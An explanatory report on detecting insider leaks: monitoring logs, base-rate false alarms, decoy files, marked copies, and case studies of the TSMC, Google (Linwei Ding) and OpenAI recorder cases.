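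Collusion is common enough to matter. In a database of insider crimes cited by Bunn and Sagan, conspiracies made up about 10% of cases. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts in most of the countries that hold bomb material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Groups also do more damage. In ACFE's fraud cases, the median loss was $55,000 for one culprit, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. The median time to discovery was 12 months for all three, so the groups stole faster.

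A two-person rule can fail even when the second person is loyal. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the men to help. Prosecutors charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Vetting could not have prevented the coercion, and under the two-person rule the thieves only had to threaten two families instead of one.

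Habit can also weaken the rule. After watching a friend do the same harmless task hundreds of times, the second person has little reason to pay attention and may sign or nod without looking. Bunn and Sagan describe similar decay in other safeguards. At a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors outside a vault every Thursday because work in the next building triggered it, so every insider knew which day to choose for a theft. At Y-12 in 2012, guards had grown so used to false alarms that three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, crossed four fences and hammered on the wall of a uranium store before anyone checked.

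The rule protects materials better than knowledge, because a witness can see a colleague take a container from a vault but not what he remembers from a document he is allowed to read. Ames carried several pounds of secret messages out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the agency no longer inspected packages staff took out. A witness in his office might have seen only an officer reading his messages, but a search at the exit could have found them.

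## Monitoring computer activity and planting decoy files

When staff read secrets on a computer, their employer can record what they open, print and send, and use software to search those records for signs of a leak. Google, for example, could use its logs to reconstruct what Linwei Ding had copied. The hard part is telling a leaker's activity from the ordinary work of thousands of colleagues.

### From logs to a decision

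*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a monitoring system on a real company's computer activity. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme that supplied the data.

The system used a program on each workstation to log file access, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing. About 5,500 employees generated some 5.5 million records a day, too many for anyone to read. The researchers therefore reduced each person's daily records to about a hundred counts and ratios, such as the number of print jobs or the share of file activity that involved removable drives.

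Each of these numbers means little without a baseline of normal activity. If an engineer copies 40 files to a removable drive, that may be the most she has copied in one day in six months. It may also be ordinary for the company that day, because everyone is moving to new laptops, or very unusual for her team, which normally works only on a server. Senator and colleagues tried all three comparisons and got their best results by ranking each day against the same person's other days. This method can miss someone who takes a few files every week, because leaking is part of his normal pattern.

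The software then combined the comparisons into a score for unusual behaviour. One of the project's best methods built artificial days by drawing each number separately from the company's records. An artificial day might combine a salesman's volume of email with a programmer's number of logins, a rare combination in real life. The software learned to distinguish real days from artificial ones, and a real day that looked artificial got a high score. It could therefore detect an unusual combination of numbers even when each number was ordinary.

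An organisation then chooses a threshold above which a score raises an alert. As with the polygraph, a lower threshold flags more leakers but also more innocent people. Finally, a human investigator looks for an explanation. Computer records often omit context, such as a new project or a change of working hours, so the investigator may need personnel files and project lists before anyone confronts the employee.

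### Fixed rules and learned detectors

The simplest monitoring software uses fixed rules, such as "raise an alert if someone copies more than 500 files to a removable drive". Security staff can easily explain such an alert to a manager or a court. But a rule catches only what its author thought of, and an insider who knows the limit can stay below it.

Learned anomaly detection doesn't need a predefined list of suspicious behaviour. It learns what is normal from past records and flags departures from it, including methods of theft that nobody foresaw. Its weakness is that unusual behaviour is usually innocent, as when people change jobs, cover for sick colleagues or work late before deadlines. Alerts can also be hard to explain if they depend on dozens of numbers at once.

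Some detectors search for a pattern specified by a person but learn from the data how unusual each match is. Senator and colleagues built one for a known type of theft, in which an ambitious employee enlists colleagues to steal parts of a product and start a rival company. The detector looked for people with a lot of file activity, added up the activity of their instant-messaging contacts, and compared the total with that of similar employees.

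### Why most alerts are false

Because leakers are rare, monitoring can flag far more innocent people than leakers, just as polygraph screening can. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 2 of whom leak, and over a year its detector flags 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. On average it will flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 leakers and 4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50 innocent people.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone is a leaker once the detector has flagged him. It divides the share of staff who leak and get flagged by the share of all staff who get flagged. The base rate here is 2 in 5,000, or 0.0004, so the calculation is

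(0.9 × 0.0004) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.01 × 0.9996) = 0.035, or 3.5%.

The alert has raised the chance that the person is guilty almost ninetyfold, from 0.04% to about 3.5%. That justifies looking at his records but not accusing him. The workload is manageable, at about one investigation a week.

The result is very different if the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff every day. It then raises about 50 false alerts each day, or 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. If each day's errors are independent of the last, the chance that an innocent employee gets at least one alert during the year is

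1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ = 0.92, or 92%.

If the detector still flags 90% of leakers over the year, they are no more likely than anyone else to have an alert, so an alert doesn't help investigators identify them. To get back to 50 false alerts a year, the daily false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. A claimed false-positive rate is therefore of little use unless the seller also states the period it covers.

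In practice, the same few people with unusual jobs or hours tend to set off many of the false alerts. Fewer innocent people therefore come under suspicion than if the errors were independent, but some of them do so repeatedly.

An employer can raise the share of flagged people who are leakers by concentrating on a group in which leaks are more common, such as staff who have just resigned. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 staff resign in a year and that one of the two leakers is among them. If the company uses the yearly detector only on those 500, it will flag on average 0.9 leakers and about 5 innocent people, so about 15% of those flagged will be leakers. However, it cannot catch the leaker who stays.

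### A test with real employees and invented attacks

Senator and colleagues monitored a company with no known leakers, so they treated all the recorded activity as innocent. A separate team then wrote imitation attacks, based on past cases, and added them to the records of suitable employees. In the main scenario, three insiders plotted by email and instant message to steal designs and start their own company. The researchers learned which records contained the attacks only after producing their results.

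In the records for September 2012, 13 people carried out attacks on 98 of the month's roughly 120,000 person-days, where one person-day is one employee's activity on one day. The table shows how many of those 98 each of two detectors ranked near the top of its list. The accuracy index is on the scale used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Learned detector, using artificial days | Detector for the "ambitious leader" pattern |
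|---|---|---|
| Accuracy index | 0.970 | 0.806 |
| Attack days in the top 50 | 2 | 9 |
| In the top 500 | 3 | 43 |
| In the top 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| In the top 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

The learned detector has a much better index, but an investigator with time for 500 cases would find only 3 attack days with it, compared with 43 using the pattern detector. An index of 0.970 means that an attack day outranks an innocent day 97% of the time. On average, then, 3% of the 120,000 innocent days, or 3,600, ranked above an attack day. The pattern detector did well on attacks that fitted its assumptions but missed 33 of the 98 attack days altogether. A company with enough investigators would want to use both detectors.

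Ranking people by their activity over a whole month gave a similar result. In October, when the records contained six attackers, the best monthly method placed all of them in the top 5% of employees, at ranks from 30th to 228th. An investigator working down the list would have had to examine 228 people to find all six, a success rate of 2.6%. Reading the messages that the attacker in 30th place sent to the others might have helped the investigator find them sooner.

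The test also showed how much a detector's score depends on the attacks it faces. A detector that looked only at web browsing did no better than guessing, because the imitation thieves hardly used the web. In another experiment, the learned detector's index fell from 0.970 to 0.793 when the researchers removed the 29 of their 83 measures that varied least from day to day. They concluded that an analyst watching a handful of obvious warning signs would probably miss such attacks.

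The false alarms in this study are more realistic than the successful detections, because they came from employees doing their ordinary work, while the attacks were staged by specialists imitating cases already discovered. Senator and colleagues said their system was not ready for use. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues later tested a prototype on eight months of real records, with attacks its developers had not anticipated, and reported that it could detect a large variety of them.

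### Synthetic records and language models

Few researchers can get a company's real records, which are full of private messages. Many use synthetic records from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University that also led the team behind the imitation attacks. In CERT's public data, a program generates the logins, emails and file activity of fictional employees, some of whom carry out scripted thefts or sabotage.

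Anyone can use simulated data without invading someone's privacy, and different teams can compare their methods on the same attacks. But simulated employees do only what their programmers thought of, so they probably do fewer unusual but innocent things than real employees. A detector may also learn patterns that exist only in the simulator. Researchers have worked on the same scripted attacks for years, so a high score may partly reflect methods adjusted to those attacks.

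Test data can also contain too many leakers. If 70 of 1,000 simulated employees are leakers, the detector from the Bayes example will flag 63 of them and about 9 innocent people. About 87% of the people it flags will then be leakers, compared with 3.5% in the company with two leakers among 5,000 staff, although the detector is no better.

Recent studies use language models to sort through the logs and alerts. A language model can read an email, a login record and a calendar entry together, and may find the innocent explanation that a score leaves out. *DMFI* (2025) trains a model further for the task, while *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) uses one without training it on examples of attacks. The second approach is attractive because real examples are scarce.

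*OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested ten language models on 2,904 synthetic records covering 51 days, of which 96.4% were irrelevant. The models had to find the evidence in the raw records, a week at a time, rather than choose from a list of answers. Some models were equally accurate in their final verdicts, but their false-alarm rates differed about a hundredfold. In the Bayes example, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce false alerts from 50 a year to one every two years, and about 78% of the people flagged would then be leakers. A company that chose a model only by the accuracy of its verdicts could therefore have far more false alarms to investigate than necessary.

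*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models both to write system logs and to look for threats in them. One log entry in a hundred was a threat, over ten times the share of attack days in the test by Senator and colleagues, which was already higher than most companies should expect. Language models may also detect threats more easily when a language model wrote them. Neither test can show how many false alarms a model would raise among real employees.

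### Decoy files

A decoy is a fake file that looks worth stealing, such as a list of passwords or the plans for an unannounced product. Nobody needs it for work, so software raises an alert when someone opens or copies it. The file may also contain a login that has no legitimate user. If someone tries that login, the company knows the file's contents have reached them, even if it did not detect them opening the file.

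*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) proposes a system for producing and placing decoy files. The system is also meant to make stealing harder work, because a thief who knows that some files are fake must work out which ones are real.

Decoys cause few false alarms because staff have hardly any innocent reason to open them. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a year half of all leakers open a decoy and one innocent employee in a thousand opens one by mistake. In the company of 5,000, the decoys would flag one leaker and about five innocent people, so about 17% of those flagged would be leakers. The anomaly detector caught 1.8 leakers but raised ten times as many false alerts.

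Employees still set off decoys by mistake when they open the wrong file or search a whole folder. *Lost in Translation*, by Voris, Boggs and Stolfo, says such false positives can interfere with legitimate work. It suggests writing decoys in a foreign language but leaving tempting details untranslated, such as company names or what looks like a login. An employee can then see at once that a decoy among his files is not his, but it may still interest an intruder who does not know what the employee keeps there.

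Decoys are best at catching people who look through files they don't know, such as someone using a colleague's account. They would also work against an employee like Khan, who read secret papers unrelated to his translation work. They are much weaker against an engineer who steals from his own project, because he knows which documents are real. Stealing from one's own project was more common among the thieves Moore and colleagues studied.

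### Individually marked copies

A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. The differences may be in the wording, the spacing or the last digit of an unimportant figure. If a copy turns up at a competitor or in a newspaper, the company compares it with its records to see who received it. This works even if the company's software did not detect the copying.

A company needs only a few variations in wording to give every employee a unique copy of a document. Two possible wordings at each of 13 places give 2¹³ = 8,192 versions, enough for 5,000 employees. If only part of the document leaks and it contains eight of those places, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, which still narrows the suspects to about 20 employees.

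Marked copies cause few false alarms because an investigation starts only after a real leak. But a match shows whose copy leaked, not necessarily who leaked it, since a colleague may have photographed it on an unattended desk. A photograph preserves the marks in the wording, but a summary or an explanation from memory does not. The company must also get hold of the leaked copy, which a foreign government or a discreet competitor is unlikely to reveal.

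### The theft of TSMC's chip secrets

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, says it discovered a serious leak through its own monitoring in 2025. The central figure, Chen Li-ming, was an engineer who had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making equipment. According to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026), he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information between late 2023 and the first half of 2025. He wanted to know how etching machines, which cut patterns into silicon, performed at TSMC. This would help his new employer win orders for the production of TSMC's newest chips, the 2-nanometre generation.

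Two of these colleagues logged in with their own accounts, opened files they were allowed to see and let Chen photograph the screen, which the computer does not record. The Taiwanese legal scholar 章 (2026) points out in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* that TSMC has not disclosed how it noticed the leak. He cites press reports of a system that logs who opens what, when, on which device and for how long. The system raises an alert when, for instance, someone inside the building appears to log in from outside, or clicks through every page of a document at a regular pace.

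According to those reports, Chen kept his sessions short to avoid a fixed rule that flagged long ones. Anomaly detection still caught the group's steady page-by-page clicking, because people normally move around a document irregularly. Security camera footage from a Starbucks where the group had met reportedly then showed Chen photographing the screen, which provided evidence to support the alert.

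*台積電內鬼洩密案 第4名工程師收押禁見3月* (王, 2026) reports that TSMC realised in June 2025 that it had a leak. The company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July, and investigators carried out searches later that month. In a statement reported in *Taiwan chip giant cracks down on potential trade secret breach* (TRT World, 2025), TSMC credited its "comprehensive and robust monitoring mechanisms" with identifying the problem early. That overstates how early it was, because Chen had by then been asking for secrets for at least a year and a half.

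The monitoring also seems to have missed one of the leakers. Chen Wei-chieh, another TSMC engineer, was not authorised to use the database he photographed. From May 2024 to June 2025 he logged in with a colleague's name and password without the colleague's knowledge, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案陳韋傑外洩「14埃米」製程機密拒不認罪 法官不輕饒*. The logs would have recorded his activity under the colleague's name, and opening those files may have been normal for that colleague.

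To check whether Tokyo Electron Taiwan had done enough to prevent the crime, prosecutors restored files from its cloud storage and found more TSMC secrets. When they confronted the recipient, Chen Li-ming, with the evidence, he named Chen Wei-chieh. Chen Wei-chieh's material concerned an even newer process, 14-angstrom (1.4 nanometres).

In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court announced the first convictions under a 2022 law that protects the country's most important technologies.

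| Defendant | Part in the case | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Asked for the secrets and photographed them | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Photographed files through a colleague's account | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | Showed files to Chen Li-ming | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Showed files to Chen Li-ming | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron Taiwan executive | Deleted photographs of the secrets | 10 months, suspended |
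| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | Fine of NT$150 million ($4.8 million), suspended if it paid the same sum to TSMC and the state |

Wu and Ko got shorter sentences because they had confessed and TSMC had forgiven them. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Lu's appeal was still pending.

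*Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Chan, 2026) reports that the judge said Chen Li-ming had acted mainly to "improve his personal work performance". Neither the court nor Tokyo Electron's own inquiry found that the company had organised the theft. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its subsidiary. Fortunately, the recipient was a supplier with good reason to cooperate with TSMC, one of its major customers.

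Computer monitoring detects less when an insider keeps notes on paper. In November 2025 TSMC sued a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel after retiring that July. Press reports alleged that he had left with dozens of boxes of handwritten notes on the 2-nanometre process, but no court had established this when 章 wrote about the case in January 2026. He had also called meetings with the research department, which he no longer supervised, and asked it for information. 章 thinks its staff could hardly have refused someone of his rank, and argues that companies find it hardest to apply their controls to the senior people who can do the most damage.

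## How Google discovered Linwei Ding's copying of AI secrets

TSMC says its own monitoring uncovered its leak. Google also kept detailed records of what its staff did, but it learned what Linwei Ding was doing from someone outside the company. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but the judge later overturned the espionage convictions and sentenced him to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

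The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of the investigation. Its claims are allegations, though trial testimony supported much of the timeline. Prosecutors also had a reason to describe Google's security favourably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

### Google's controls

The indictment lists these controls:

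| Control | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Restricted access | Only staff whose jobs related to the subject could open certain sensitive files, including the secrets in this case |
| Data loss prevention | Software monitored and logged certain transfers to and from Google's network |
| Activity logs | Google recorded what staff did on the network, including transfers to services such as Google Drive |
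| Badge and login comparison | If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system was supposed to alert the security team |
| Limits by country | Staff had to report remote work abroad, and Google automatically limited network access for people travelling to countries such as China, North Korea and Iran |
| Contracts and training | Staff agreed not to keep confidential files after leaving or to take on competing work, and had regular security training |

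Access restrictions did little to stop Ding, because his job entitled him to see confidential files about the data centres. His lawyers also disputed how restricted the files were, saying that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some of the files carried no confidentiality notice, and one of the lawyers told the jury that nobody seemed to understand Google's labels, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports.

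The jury implicitly accepted that Google's measures were reasonable when it convicted Ding of theft, but that is a lower standard than being able to catch a thief. If the defence's figure is right, a list of everyone with access would have been nearly useless for finding a suspect, whereas the team hunting for Ames could start with a list of 198 names.

### From the first upload to the discovery

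Most of the dates below come from the indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading Google files to a personal cloud account |
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | He stays in China, where he meets investors on Rongshu's behalf |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of these uploads, which total more than 1,000 files |
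| By 30 May 2023 | He founds his own start-up, Zhisuan |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, from China, to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him, and he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
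| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the presentation, searches its old logs and finds the earlier uploads |

Google discovered the main theft about 19 months (587 days) after the first upload. It noticed the upload of 2 December within six days. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that Ding had copied documents in a way that removed information the monitoring software relied on, according to The Wire China, a news magazine whose reporter attended the trial. Neither this testimony nor the indictment explains why Google noticed the December upload when it had missed the others.

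The December upload contained 66 files. Some held information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that Ding was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, video-called Ding at 9 a.m. California time on 8 December, when it was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he didn't think Ding was in the office. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and was not looking for another job. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information. Fuller then closed the case.

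Google could have checked this statement against its logs, which already recorded the earlier uploads. Ding still had those files in his personal account. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the statement. If Google had searched its logs on 8 December, it would have discovered the main theft only three weeks sooner, but it might have prevented the second copy.

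Google acted much faster after it heard about the presentation, suspending Ding's access to its internal network within about an hour, according to The Wire China. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. At about 8 a.m. he deleted thousands of copied files from his work laptop. Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour later, after the logs had recorded the deletions.

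Google collected the laptop and Ding's work phone on 4 January and referred the case to the FBI the following day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight. If the tip had come ten days later, he could have been in China and out of the FBI's reach, just as Khan was in Pakistan when Veerman described his suspicions in detail. A Google spokesman said the company had strict safeguards and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement, according to 24 Kanal's *Інженер Google викрав комерційні таємниці компанії про ШІ, щоб передати їх Китаю*. It is fair to call the referral quick if the time is counted from the tip.

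Estimates of how much Ding copied kept growing. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 files, and the indictment that replaced it a year later listed more than 1,000. The final figure was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of these documents as trade secrets. Press reports sometimes confuse pages with documents. For example, The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) reports over 2,000 documents, but the Justice Department reported more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets.

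### The missed signals

Ding never told Google about his work for Rongshu or Zhisuan, although his contract barred outside work that conflicted with Google's business. Much of the evidence was in messages he exchanged with people in China, which Google had no obvious way to see. But logs on his work laptop showed that an executive of MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up programme he was applying to, opened a product video on 22 August 2023. Ding had uploaded the video to his personal account three days earlier and let anyone with the link watch it. Prosecutors alleged that it showed Google's technology. Google did not learn that he was running Zhisuan until 29 December.

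MiraclePlus could also have exposed Ding's second job. It asked him for professional references, and he named a Google vice-president he had never met. Prosecutors said Ding had created the email address he gave for the man. If MiraclePlus had instead contacted the vice-president through Google, Google could have learned about Zhisuan roughly four months earlier.

Ding went to China in October 2022 and stayed for nearly five months. Google logged the internet addresses from which staff connected and had a rule limiting access from China. The indictment does not say what either control showed during this stay, whether Ding had reported the trip, or when Google noticed how long he had been away. Many people have innocent reasons for a long stay abroad, so the trip would have been weak evidence of theft. It would have been more suspicious if Google had known that he was meeting investors there.

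Google more clearly failed to detect the misuse of Ding's badge. A colleague scanned the badge at Ding's Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. The scans placed him in California, but his laptop's internet address placed him in China. Google had designed its comparison of badge and login records to catch such mismatches, but The Wire China reports that it failed to flag this one. Investigators noticed the scans on 29 December, 25 days after the first, when they reviewed camera footage from the entrance. Neither the indictment nor the trial report explains why the comparison failed. Even without it, someone could have found the mismatch on 8 December by checking the badge records against Fuller's impression that Ding was not in the office.

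The colleague was Ding's intern. She testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up. She also said that after Google told staff to return to the office in 2023, it was not unusual for employees to scan one another's badges. If so, badge records did not reliably show where people were, and many mismatches would have had nothing to do with theft.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence intelligence official, called Google's handling of insider threats "horrific". Google's security staff pointed to the amount of data. One system logged about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another logged six million uploads and downloads. This volume helps explain how Google missed over 1,000 uploads in a year, but it is a weaker excuse for closing the case in December, when investigators had already singled out one employee and could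 have searched his records.

### How the tip and the old logs exposed him

Google found out about the Beijing presentation about five weeks after Ding gave it, but it is not publicly known who told the company. Ding had made himself easy to notice. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems of this size. The day after the presentation, MiraclePlus published a summary that named him and described his work at Google.

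The presentation showed that Ding had a second job and was telling investors he could reproduce Google's system. It did not prove that he had copied anything, since he might have tried to reproduce the system from memory. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. There was also no sign of a rival product built from the files that could have exposed him. Google might never have noticed an engineer who took the same files and quietly joined a Chinese company.

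The tip gave Google's investigators a name, which made the logs far easier to search. At six million transfers a day, Google would have logged about 2.1 billion during the 346 days from Ding's first upload to the last one in May 2023. His 1,255 documents would have been roughly one transfer in 1.7 million. If 160,000 people had each made an equal share of the transfers, each person's record would contain about 13,000, and roughly one entry in ten in Ding's record would be a stolen document. Many of his files were also easy to recognise because their names matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips.

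This kind of search, called a retrospective log search, works only if the company has kept the logs. Google Cloud warns that digital evidence sometimes disappears before an investigation begins. Google's logs went back at least 19 months. With only six months of logs, the investigators would have found none of the uploads made between May 2022 and May 2023. With a year of logs, they would have missed the nearly 600 documents uploaded from May to July 2022, including 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets. The FBI might still have found the files in Ding's account, but Google would have had much less evidence to persuade the FBI to look there.

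Old logs can also help show why someone copied files. At trial, prosecutors compared the dates of Ding's uploads with his dealings in China and argued that he copied more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government. He made his first upload in the same month as a call with Rongshu's chairman, who was looking for a chief technology officer.

Ding's case also shows why a company should check further back than a leaver's last few weeks. Like most of the thieves Moore and colleagues studied, Ding took something within a month of resigning, when he uploaded the 66 files. A check limited to his final month would have found those files but missed the main series of uploads, which ended nearly eight months before he resigned.

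## The hidden recorder at OpenAI and files taken by departing staff

Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, but a hidden recorder captures speech without using the company's network. OpenAI staff found one on 30 September 2026 when they searched an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations or trying to, not with espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

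### How OpenAI traced the recorder

A team that specialises in looking for hidden surveillance equipment found the recorder behind a television, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s Security Scare*. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarising a Financial Times report, describes the search as routine. If so, OpenAI did not need to suspect anyone to find the device.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI dated the recorder's installation to about 28 September. OpenAI knew that someone had tried to record its executives, but the recorder's contents were encrypted, so the company did not know who had installed it or what it had captured.

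| Date in 2026 | Event, according to prosecutors or OpenAI |
|---|---|
| September | Alfozan records dozens of meetings at OpenAI |
| About 28 September | He installs the recorder in the conference room |
| 30 September | OpenAI finds it |
| 5 October | A new camera films him in the room, and staff find a second recorder in his bag |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him |
| 12 October | Date of his one-way flight to Saudi Arabia |

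The conference room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. This was weak evidence by itself, because people often walk past meeting rooms. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television, where few people would look unless they knew about the device.

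Staff also opened a bag that someone had left unattended in another room. It contained a similar recorder, along with Alfozan's wallet and identification.

OpenAI says it identified the employee who planted the device by using its own AI models to understand the device and where it came from. The company sells these models, and its statement does not distinguish their contribution from that of the cameras. The camera footage and the bag would have pointed to Alfozan without the models.

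Alfozan stayed on OpenAI's staff for nine days after the search. The delay produced the most incriminating evidence against him, all from 5 October, but it also kept a suspect inside the company. An employer can move sensitive meetings and quietly restrict the suspect's access. If it cuts him off too abruptly, he may realise he is under suspicion and destroy evidence, as Ding did when he deleted files from his laptop.

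OpenAI could not have waited much longer. Alfozan was due to leave the US three days after his arrest, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

### What investigators say they found

The later court filings describe far more recording than the first complaint did. On 23 November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's personal laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3. The next day, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices and that dozens were of OpenAI meetings, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports. The other recordings may be unrelated to the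 company.

The recorder that OpenAI found cannot have recorded all this audio if the company dated its installation correctly. Recording continuously for three full days, from 28 to 30 September, would produce 72 hours, less than half of the total. Most of the audio must come from earlier recordings or other devices. Prosecutors say that Alfozan's phone contained photographs of other hidden devices in OpenAI's offices, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI defendant’s Saudi royal contacts*. OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, but prosecutors say the recording had gone on for several weeks.

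Alfozan allegedly sorted the recordings by date, named them after their contents and transcribed them with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* adds that he uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone also held pictures of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company. The reported filings do not allege that he gave any of this material to anyone else.

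In October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The later filings do not contradict this, since they concern recordings and a photographed agreement. But the statement does not rule out the loss of training secrets, because an executive or researcher can explain a valuable method aloud in a few minutes.

### The questions he put to an AI tool

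Prosecutors also have a record of what Alfozan asked Codex, an OpenAI tool that staff use at work. According to the complaint, he asked about the company's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. According to later filings, he repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September. Alfozan allegedly looked for information about the visit and then tried to find out what colleagues had written about it in internal messages.

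He also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Without such a tool, an employee might have had to search several systems or ask colleagues, who could have wondered why he wanted to know. An AI assistant can gather the information in one answer if the company's access rules allow it.

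The assistant's log is useful to investigators for the same reason. Unlike a record of opened files, which shows what someone read, a typed question often shows what he hoped to learn. Yet these questions would have been a poor first warning, because thousands of employees need to find meeting rooms, and a Saudi employee might well be curious about his employer's dealings with his own country. The questions became suspicious mainly after OpenAI found a recorder in one of the rooms.

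### The Saudi contacts and the defence

Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, and a partner at Raed Ventures, an investment fund in Riyadh. Prosecutors say that in August and September he was in contact with communications ministry officials, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. Alswaha attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco that September.

Alfozan also exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors take to mean full agreement, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested, according to the Hindustan Times. After his arrest, his wife and baby son flew out of the country on tickets that prosecutors say a member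 of the Saudi military paid for.

These contacts would be natural for an investor with business in both countries, and a job offer does not show that someone was told to spy. The October filing that described the royal's messages did not allege that the royal had told Alfozan to record anyone. An earlier Saudi case rested on more direct evidence. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia, passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars in return, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The reported filings against Alfozan mention no payment for recordings.

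His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. They say his planned move to Saudi Arabia had to do with his family and immigration circumstances. The prosecutors' own filings give this account some support. In October he allegedly wrote to a member of the royal family about joining a Saudi start-up after OpenAI's stock market listing, planned for 2027, which suggests that he did not see the October flight as the end of his career at OpenAI.

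Curiosity is a less convincing explanation for dozens of secret recordings that he had transcribed and filed by subject, if prosecutors can prove that he did this. He could still have made them for a government, a future employer or himself, or just in case, as many of the thieves Moore and colleagues studied did.

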